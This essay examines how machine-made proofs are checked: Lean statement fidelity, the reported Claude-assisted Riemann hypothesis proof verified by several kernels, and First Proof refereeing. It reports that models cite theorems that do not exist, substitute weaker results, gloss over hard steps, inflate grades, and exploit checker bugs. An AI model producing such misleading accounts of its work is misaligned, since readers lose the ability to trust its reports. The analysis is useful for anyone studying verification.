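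Readers who care only about the theorem need to know which versions of the problem it covers. The result covers versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, but Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without one. Someone could read in the announcement that Lean had accepted the proof and still misunderstand which theorem it proved. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the result, and part of that review was to compare the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

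### What an undecidability theorem implies for one statement

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully. They compare the task with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Their argument uses an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a certain number of variables and picks one of them, *p*. The author then defines *n* as the least natural number for which

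*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*₉. Finally, the author sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The equation is school algebra. But if a solution exists for every *n*, the number the author defined does not exist, and neither does *r*. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then decline to translate the remark. To do this reliably, the translator would have to decide for every polynomial on the list whether a suitable *n* exists.

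Bastounis and colleagues prove that this is harder than the halting problem. Confirming that a particular *n* is suitable means ruling out infinitely many possible solutions. A device that solved the halting problem could do this, because it could tell whether a program searching for a solution would ever stop. But there are also infinitely many values of *n* to try, and even with this device, no program could always tell whether any of them is suitable. By adding further layers of "for every" and "there is", they construct an endless series of harder versions. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of their hierarchy.

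The theorem is about a translator that has to handle every polynomial on an infinite list. It does not imply that any particular text is hard to translate, just as programmers can prove that particular programs halt despite Turing's theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the translator has to know that the zeta function extends beyond the original sum in exactly one way. Mathematicians settled that in the nineteenth century, and the two Mathlib theorems identify the function. So the theorem about translators gives readers no reason to doubt Mathlib's one-line statement.

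There is also a way to translate the imaginary textbook. In 1905 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that "the present King of France is bald" means, in part, that there is a King of France. A translator who followed Russell would write "there is a least *n* with this property, and (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1". The translator could do this mechanically for every polynomial, without knowing whether *n* exists. If *n* did not exist, the formal statement would be false, and a sound checker would never accept a proof of it. The only difficulty would then be finding a proof, which logicians since Turing have expected to be difficult.

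A reader who wants to know what Lean has established is better off when the translation states the assumption that *n* exists. Bastounis and colleagues could fairly reply that this changes the meaning, because the textbook's author took the existence of *n* for granted and did not mean to assert it.

### Ways to review a statement

Someone who can't read Lean can ask a person or a model to translate the formal statement back into prose. The translation has to be literal. If somebody had translated Loeffler's first version as "every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2", a reader couldn't have seen that a clause was missing. A literal translation would include the phrase "every complex number at which Mathlib's zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4 and so on", and a careful reader might then have asked about 1. It also helps if the translator hasn't seen the original claim, because then they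 can't fill in what the author meant. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone has to check this translation too. Eigner and colleagues, who use the method, treat it only as a signal.

Eigner and colleagues also recommend changing one hypothesis or constant at a time and repeating the check. If a proof still works without a hypothesis that ought to matter, it never used that hypothesis. For a conjecture without a proof, a reader can do something similar by asking whether known facts settle the changed statement:

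| Change to the Riemann hypothesis | What happens |
|---|---|
| Leave out "ζ(*s*) = 0" | The statement is false, since *s* = 2 has real part 2 |
| Leave out the clause about −2, −4 and so on | It is false, since ζ(−2) = 0 |
| Leave out "*s* is not 1" | Nothing changes, since Lean's ζ(1) is about −0.98 |
| Write *n* for *n* + 1 | Nothing changes: this also excludes *s* = 0, but ζ(0) = −1/2 |
| Write 1/3 for 1/2 | It is false, because of the zero near 1/2 + 14.13*i* |

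This test shows whether the parts on the page matter, but it can't reveal that a part is missing.

Another approach is to prove familiar facts about a new definition. Loeffler and Stoll proved in Lean that ζ(2) = π²/6, that the zeta function equals Euler's product over the prime numbers, and that its values at *s* and 1 − *s* are related as expected. They also used the function to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass all these tests, but they wouldn't have exposed the problem at *s* = 1, because none of them depends on the default value there.

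Proving that two independently written statements are equivalent is stronger evidence, since a mistake would have to affect both. Gomes and Kontorovich formalised the Riemann hypothesis using another function, eta:

η(*s*) = 1 − 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* − … = (1 − 2^(1−*s*)) ζ(*s*)

In their version, every zero of eta with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. DIMACS's *Introduction to Formalization* lays out the definitions this statement depends on, from absolute values through Cauchy sequences to the real and complex numbers. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent, but had not tried.

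Such a proof would also test details that are easy to overlook. Fungrim's version for the zeta function includes the edges of the strip, where the real part is exactly 0 or 1. This is harmless because zeta has no zeros there. But the factor 1 − 2^(1−*s*) is zero at about 1 + 9.06*i*, so eta has a zero on the edge. A statement about eta that used Fungrim's range would therefore be false, even though both original statements are correct.

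People also find mistakes in a definition by using it. Loeffler and Stoll report that their work on theta functions, which they needed for the zeta function, was unexpectedly used in verified privacy software for Amazon Web Services. A definition that a model has just written for one theorem hasn't been tested by use elsewhere. *TAIL* (Vergo, 2025), a template for AI-generated Lean proofs, therefore offers a strict mode that forbids new definitions. A reader then has to understand only the statement and Mathlib's own terms. Authors can't use this mode if their theorem is about a concept that Mathlib lacks, as many research results are.

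### Who does the comparing

Readers can check a formal statement more easily if they don't have to search the whole proof for it. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate directory and checking the proofs against them with tools such as Comparator. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs, encourages the same practice. The mathematician Terence Tao announced the registry in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, and listed three things to check: that Lean accepts the proofs, that they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the informal ones in meaning. Programs can do most of the checking for the first two. For the third, Palomar's template puts the statement in a small file for readers to examine.

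Tau Ceti is a shared library in which AI systems write all the code. According to its GitHub page, people write the plans and the rules for review, and AI systems carry out the reviews. AI systems can review far more statements than people could read, but an AI reviewer may misunderstand a statement in the same way as the AI that wrote it.

In 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. They relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. The project's paper said that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. The project claimed about 60% for the algebraic geometry book, but Brian Nugent,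 who looked at it, thought that the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

These readers chose which books to look at, so their comments don't give an error rate for the whole library or for AI translation in general. McCarthy's figure is also one person's judgment. Still, the gap between 56% and 0% for the same book is far too large for strict marking to explain. It shows that a count of accepted theorems is a poor measure of statement fidelity.

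Human attention is scarce, however. OpenAI released more than 700 machine-written manuscripts in October 2026, and Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. They propose that a person should decide only at four points:

- Before the tools run, the person states the claims and how to read anything ambiguous in them.
- After the tools have run, the person reviews the readings that the system chose.
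- After an audit has compared the formal statements with the claims, the person decides what to do about each mismatch.
- At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper.

They tried the first part of this procedure on two claims, one of which was that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*) for non-negative *x* is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…. The system tested 0.37 as both an exact value and a rounded one, because the choice could affect the verdict. Lean proved the rounded claim and refuted the exact one, so the author has to correct the sentence only if they meant the exact value.

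Two short claims can't show how often the procedure catches mistakes, and Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on them. The same AI model also wrote the statements for all three programs (Lean, MATLAB and the Wolfram Language). If it misreads a claim, the programs may give matching results for the wrong statement, and only someone who knows what the author meant will notice.

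## What was checked in the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He released a Lean library instead of a paper. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person reading one line a minute for forty hours a week would need about 139 years to finish it.

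Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts of the proof Claude had worked out. He had taken his description of them from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names higher-rank automorphic forms, a family of highly symmetric functions, as one subject he had not fully mastered. So nobody could vouch for the theorem by having worked through the whole argument. In the case Paul Teller imagined, he could not follow a colleague's proof, but he could assume that she had followed it herself.

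### What each check bears on

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, who had helped spot the missing clause in Loeffler's first formal statement, had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does the code prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean?

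On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement that addressed all four. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, coordinated much of the checking and kept a public log. The table combines the checks in the joint statement with Sutherland's results up to 22 November. Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the checks in the statement, and Head Topics and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* report Sutherland's results.

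| Check | Condition it bears on | State on 22 November | Who could see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | The steps: Lean finds no error while building the proof | Passed | Anyone who built the library, as dozens of people did |
| List the axioms | The premises: the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms | Passed for all five main theorems | Anyone with a compiled copy |
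| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | The conclusion: it is the Riemann hypothesis, not something similar | Two tools found an exact match | Anyone who ran the tools |
| Run Lean's kernel on each file | The steps: each one follows by Lean's rules | Passed | Anyone who repeated the run |
| Run other checkers on the exported proof | The same steps, in case Lean's kernel has a bug | Passed | Anyone with the export |
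| Run Lean's kernel on the whole export, and an end-to-end check | The same steps, in a single run | Still running | Nobody yet |
| Derive equivalent statements | The conclusion: Mathlib's zeta function behaves as it should | Done | Anyone who understands the equivalent statements |

Readers who did none of this could follow Sutherland's log. The proof's premises, steps and conclusion didn't change over that weekend, so it was as good on Friday as on Sunday. The second and third checkers gave people better reason to believe the first one, and so helped them recognize that the proof was valid.

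The checkers read an export of the proof, a file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. The file contains no code for the computer to run, so a malicious program in Alpöge's files could not interfere with the checkers. Dozens of people built the library and obtained the same export, and Sutherland got an identical file from a machine with no network connection. Everyone was therefore checking the same proof. A fault on one person's computer would probably have produced a different file.

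According to Head Topics, nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes and another checker, con-leche, in just over three. Lean4Lean also accepted every file, although five needed a higher computation limit. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is a stronger guarantee than testing, but by Gödel's theorem it must rest on assumptions beyond the checker's own logic.

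*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) lists two unfinished checks, the run of Lean's official kernel over the complete export and the end-to-end check. Other completed checks make these gaps less worrying. The same kernel had already accepted every file separately. Checking a file separately takes its imports as given, so the separate results cover the whole proof only if the imported files are the ones that passed. A single run over the export removes this assumption, and nanoda and con-leche had each completed one.

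Using several checkers was especially important because a model had helped to find the proof, and models can stumble on bugs in Lean, as DeepSeek's did. An invalid proof would have had to get past all of the programs, which different people wrote in different languages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of the programs had unnoticed bugs at once, but even perfect checkers would accept a proof of the wrong theorem or one that rests on a false axiom. The comparison with Mathlib's statement addresses the first possibility, and the list of axioms addresses the second.

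### Equivalent statements and wider ones

Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements that are true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is. The value of this is easiest to see with an equivalent that doesn't mention the zeta function. Jeffrey Lagarias found one in 2002. Add up all the divisors of a whole number *n* and call the total σ(*n*). Let *H* be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every *n*,

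σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + e^*H* ln *H*

For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right side of the inequality is about 28.32. Someone who has a formal proof of this inequality for every *n* only has to understand divisors, fractions and logarithms. They do not need to know how Mathlib defines the zeta function or what value it has at 1, because the proof of the inequality would still hold if that definition were wrong.

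The five main theorems also include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis, so anyone who wants to use the generalised one has to rely on Sutherland's checks or run their own. The proof does not cover some wider families of L-functions.

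On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to one of these families. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check confirmed that the code builds and uses three additional axioms, which Axiom Math had declared. These axioms stand for published theorems, and someone still has to compare them with the published statements. Lean's acceptance therefore establishes less here than it does for Alpöge's proof, which has no such premises.

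### The shorter versions

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter proofs, made with Claude, of the same five theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, excluding comments and blank lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line proof the next day and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also went well.

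IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that cut across the original files, and then compacted it again. He also replaced some parts with completely different arguments. Other people had tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

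The short versions are further evidence for the theorem, because one correct proof is enough. If the long proof had depended on exploiting a bug in a checker, the rewriting would have had to preserve that exploit or introduce another. Sernau's team also replayed every file through Lean's kernel and ran Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron on the result. But parts of the argument are new, so studying a short version will not always show how the original worked.

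Reading 76,000 lines at one line a minute would take about 32 working weeks, though many of the lines would take much longer than a minute. Tymoczko said that checking the computer's work in the four-colour proof by hand would take more than a lifetime, but that is no longer true of the Riemann hypothesis proof. According to the project's own description, only machines have verified the proof and no mathematician has read it through.

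### Three readers

A reader who can run the tools and understand their output can build the library, list its axioms, compare its theorem with Mathlib's and put the export through several checkers, as Rubinstein did at Waterloo. She doesn't have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, but she does have to trust the checkers' code and her computer. She also needs enough number theory to tell that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A programmer without that knowledge could confirm that the checkers accept a theorem called `RiemannHypothesis`, but would have to ask someone else whether it states the Riemann hypothesis.

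The original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, according to IT之家, while the compact version takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 GB of memory if Mathlib is already built. Many more people can therefore run the checks themselves.

A mathematician who can read the statement but not run the tools can still check that Mathlib's definition expresses Riemann's conjecture. Loeffler and Stoll published the definition in 2025, before there was any proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit this one. Once she has checked it, she knows that the hypothesis is true if the checkers' verdict is correct. She has to trust other people for that verdict, but anyone with a suitable computer can repeat what they did, so a false report would be easy to expose.

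The mathematicians who commented publicly were nearly certain that the proof was correct, although nobody had read it. Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero", and Diario TI reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% sure. Xataka notes that twelve referees were similarly confident, at 99%, in Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, after working on it for four years.

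The third reader, a layperson who relies on the news, cannot check the statement or the proof, so he has to judge the people who did. He has some reason to be suspicious, because the announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. But Sutherland and Rubinstein work at universities, and they described checks that others could repeat. That is much better evidence than Alpöge's belief in his own proof or the number of newspapers that reported it.

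Alpöge's note gave the length of a written version as 250,000 pages, and many outlets repeated the figure. Techno-Science reports that on 23 November he said he had been joking and apologised. The number of outlets repeating the figure added no evidence for it, because they all relied on one sentence in his note. The news coverage also differs on technical details. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with the formal guarantee that Mint, reporting on the joint statement, attributes to con-leche and con-ron.

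A lay reader can guard against some of this by looking for who ran a check and when. IBTimes UK wrote that nobody had independently verified the proof, but that report was out of date a day later. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives a reason to accept the verdict: separately written kernels are unlikely to share a bug. A lay reader can follow this argument without knowing Lean, but has to trust that the kernels really are independent.

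### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

None of these readers has learnt why the zeros lie where they do, though for some purposes this doesn't matter. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation, and those theorems now hold without the assumption.

The Miller–Rabin test for primes, for example, uses randomly chosen numbers. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that the test would not need random choices if the generalised hypothesis were true. Eric Bach later proved that trying every number up to 2(ln *N*)² would then be enough to prove an odd number *N* prime. For a number the size of Cole's, that means trying about 4,300 numbers. Someone who relies on this result needs to know only that the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Other theorems assume it for wider families, so their users have to check which version they need.

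Many mathematicians want more than a checker's verdict, which doesn't provide an understanding of the proof. Maynard told reporters he was "super excited" to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a Chilean number theorist, spoke to Scientific American before the checks were finished. He said a proof that was both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

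A mathematician who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail, and why, and which steps of the final proof matter most. Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Published papers usually include some of it. Alpöge's release contained little of it, and only one of the files had any comments, according to IT之家.

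The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, issued by a group of mathematicians in 2026, lists both certainty and understanding among the things that proofs provide. It raises the question of whether protecting its values may be worth a delay in getting results. In July, profbachman considered a harder choice in a piece also titled *The Leiden Declaration*. If the Riemann hypothesis is true but its shortest proof is ten billion lines long, mathematicians who insisted on understanding would never settle the question.

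That is a strong argument for accepting such a proof as knowledge of the theorem, but it doesn't make understanding less valuable. A long first proof is also poor evidence that no short one exists. For example, according to Superinteressante, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

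The dispute is partly about what mathematics is for, so both sides could accept every check in Sutherland's log and still disagree. ENTER.CO reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to presenting this kind of work as progress in mathematics, and that other researchers accused the group of defending its profession against a new way of doing mathematics.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its main conditions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), are publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A correct proof can go years without meeting these conditions because they depend on recognition by a whole community. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. By early December its president, Martin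 Bridson, had called the announcement historic, but the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Bridson said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

Meanwhile, people have begun to work out why the proof succeeds. Alpöge's note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the argument back to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same zero. A polynomial of degree 10 has at most ten zeros, counted with multiplicity, so it can have at most three distinct zeros of multiplicity 3. If one can build a polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity at every point of interest, there can't be many such points.

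In calculus, mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but they can't differentiate a whole number. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude imitated differentiation with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*. Rubinstein has since explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a simple case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0.

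Rubinstein's longer account, which he wrote with help from three AI systems, ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked proofs of several intermediate results. AI systems wrote much of two other expositions, which run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. By 1 December, no person had independently reviewed either in full. Lean has checked the code but not these expositions, so an error in one could give readers a wrong explanation of a true theorem.

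## How should a machine's prose proof be checked when there is no formal version?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts from a test in which it posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results. Roughly 215 of the main results, or 58%, have no Lean version, so readers have only the prose. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain mistakes.

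The first withdrawals came within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which spoilt an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 others. The withdrawals probably explain why press reports give the number of manuscripts as 722, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives it as 719. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that the company had released about half the results without full verification.

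When a result has no formal version, someone has to read the prose and judge whether the argument works. The formalised results also needed checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### How well experts check proofs

Mathematicians disagree even about short proofs. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They were divided, and those who accepted the argument usually didn't change their minds after reading a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. They seem to have disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, and adding more referees is unlikely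 to settle that easily.

Long proofs exhaust referees. Hales and Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The referees told the *Annals of Mathematics* that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it, because they could not check all the computer calculations and had no energy left to go on. They had found no error, which is weaker than having verified every part. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write a formal proof, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014.

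Readers also take shortcuts. Weber, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2014) argued in *How Mathematicians Obtain Conviction* that mathematicians sometimes become convinced of a result by examples or by the standing of its source. An experienced reader can also often tell within a page that a paper is not worth checking, because an author who doesn't understand a subject tends to misuse its terms or choose clumsy notation.

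These clues are much less useful in machine-written prose. Terence Tao told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that a model's proof can look flawless because training rewards text that looks correct. He added that the errors are often subtle but, once found, are ones no human would have made.

### First Proof

The best evidence about machine-written prose proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first ten questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The organisers did not formally grade the attempts people sent in. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they soon found some of these nearly impossible to vet.

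OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, and early encouragement from a few experts proved a poor substitute for refereeing. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least six attempts had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. One of the six was the attempt at problem 2. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, OpenAI wrote that it now believed this attempt was incorrect, after the organisers had published their commentary and other mathematicians had analysed the argument.

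*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Four AI systems each had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help, and thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection.

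Some referees were unsure whether an error called for minor or major revisions. The organisers told them to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Any reader can use this test to tell a slip from a gap in the argument.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system solved a problem about random differential equations by a new route that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT. The failed solutions show which checks are worth making:

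| Check | What it exposed |
|---|---|
| Compare the theorem proved with the one asked for | One solution to Guth's problem proved a different, weaker theorem |
| Look up the cited result | Another quoted a theorem equivalent to the problem and credited it to an earlier paper of Guth's, which does not contain it |
| Change the scale | In two inequalities, doubling every length multiplied one side by 16 and the other by 32, so neither could hold at every size |
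| Look for a counterexample | Referees found one to the main lemma of a solution in probability |
| Ask what else the lemma would prove | A slightly weaker form of one lemma would have settled a version of a conjecture that is still open |

A referee can look up a citation or change the scale in a few minutes, but has to know the field to recognise that a lemma is an open conjecture in slightly altered form.

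Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the solutions were often meticulous on routine parts and cursory on the hardest steps, sometimes with a remark that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". Readers tend to assume that a proof that is careful on small points is careful throughout, and here that assumption would have misled them. It is better to work out where the difficulty lies and read that part first.

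For each problem, the First Proof referees had the help of a human solution of at most eight pages and a note from its author on what was new in it. Someone refereeing a proof of an open problem has no such solution or note to work from.

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October. The best system answered nine of the ten problems correctly, up from seven in the second round. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven correctly, and only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. Missing citations make the referee's work harder even when the proof is correct, because she can't see which steps other people have already checked.

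Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade all five systems in that round. That is 60 days of expert work for at most 50 solutions, or at least 1.2 days each. At that rate, refereeing the 719 October manuscripts would take about 860 days, even if they were all as short as the First Proof solutions.

### How well models find mistakes

Because experts have so little time, researchers have tested models as graders. Early results were discouraging. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had both people and models grade models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The model graders inflated the marks by up to a factor of twenty. A few months later, in *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 5,000 machine-written proofs with human verdicts and found that the best model graders came fairly close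 to human ones.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tried harder material. The simplest way to use a model is to give it the whole proof and ask for the errors. They compared this with a method that works on small pieces:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks in ordinary language. Each block has its own premises, conclusion and argument.
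2. The model checks each block separately, taking for granted the earlier results that the block uses.
3. It goes through the objections, sets aside harmless ones such as typos, and gives a verdict.
4. It can repeat the process several times, and the proof fails if any run finds an error.

In one olympiad solution, an early block proved that a set never contains both a number and its negative. A later block used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The mistake is much easier to see when the two claims are next to each other than when pages of argument separate them.

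The three tests gave these results:

| Proofs | Known errors found | Objections that matched no known error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 machine-written solutions to competition problems | About 90% by either method, after eight runs | 28% fewer per proof with blocks |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected | Roughly 60% by either method after eight runs, somewhat more with blocks | Several per paper |
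| 16 First Proof solutions with 24 errors | 66% with blocks, 54% without, in one run | 23% of objections with blocks, 24% without |

Some of the objections to the research papers that matched no disclosed error may have been right, because the authors had disclosed only the errors they knew about. The referees' reports on the First Proof solutions give a fuller list of errors. In a single run on those solutions, the block method missed about eight of the 24 errors, and nearly a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had found.

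These figures don't show how often a grader accepts a wrong proof or rejects a correct one. A grader can miss one error and still reject the proof because of another. Only three of the 16 First Proof solutions were correct, too few to estimate how often the grader would reject a correct proof. Barkallah and colleagues kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. Another model decided whether each objection matched an error in the referees' reports.

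The work predates GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may well be better graders. But a model that is good at finding proofs may not be good at judging them. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

### What a grader's approval is worth

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 30% are correct, and that a grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones:

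| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 300 correct proofs | 285 | 15 |
| 700 wrong proofs | 70 | 630 |

The grader accepts 355 proofs, of which 285 are correct. About one in five accepted proofs is therefore wrong, even though the grader rejects 90% of the incorrect proofs.

How far the grader's approval can be trusted depends heavily on how many of the proofs were correct to begin with. If only 10% were, the grader would accept 90 wrong proofs for every 95 correct ones, so an accepted proof would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. On hard open problems, the share of correct proofs may be closer to 10%. A reader therefore needs to know how often the model succeeds on problems of that difficulty, as well as how good the grader is.

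Selection makes matters worse. Suppose that a problem is too hard for the model, but somebody has it write 50 different proofs, all of them wrong, and gives each one to the same grader. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one proof passes is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

On average, five of the 50 attempts will pass. Anyone who publishes one of the five can truthfully report that the grader approved it, but the grader was almost certain to approve at least one attempt whether or not the model could solve the problem. A reader who also knew that the other 45 had failed would be much more suspicious.

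So a reader has reason to ask how many attempts there were and who chose among them. In February OpenAI disclosed that for some First Proof problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to present. In the later rounds the organisers allowed each system one answer per problem. This rules out choosing an answer after seeing the verdict, although a system can still write many drafts and submit the one that its own grader scores highest. The referees then see the drafts that were hardest for that grader to fault. In the third round the organisers also gave negative scores for wrong answers, so that a system with no good proof would do better to submit nothing.

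### Graders with the same blind spots

Having two graders check each proof can help a great deal. If each accepts 10% of wrong proofs and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1% of wrong proofs. Among the 1,000 proofs in the example, both would accept about 271 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so more than 97% of the proofs accepted by both would be correct.

But suppose that 8% of the wrong proofs contain a flaw that neither grader can see, such as a false claim about a book that neither has read. Each grader still accepts 10% of the wrong proofs, but only the other 2% are independent mistakes. Just over 8% will now get past both graders. With ten graders, about 8% would still get through, because all ten would miss the same flaw.

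Adding more such graders can lower the share of accepted proofs that are correct. If each of ten graders independently rejects 5% of correct proofs and all ten must approve a proof, only about 60% of the correct proofs are accepted. That leaves 180 correct proofs and 56 wrong ones, so 76% of the accepted proofs are correct, compared with 80% for a single grader.

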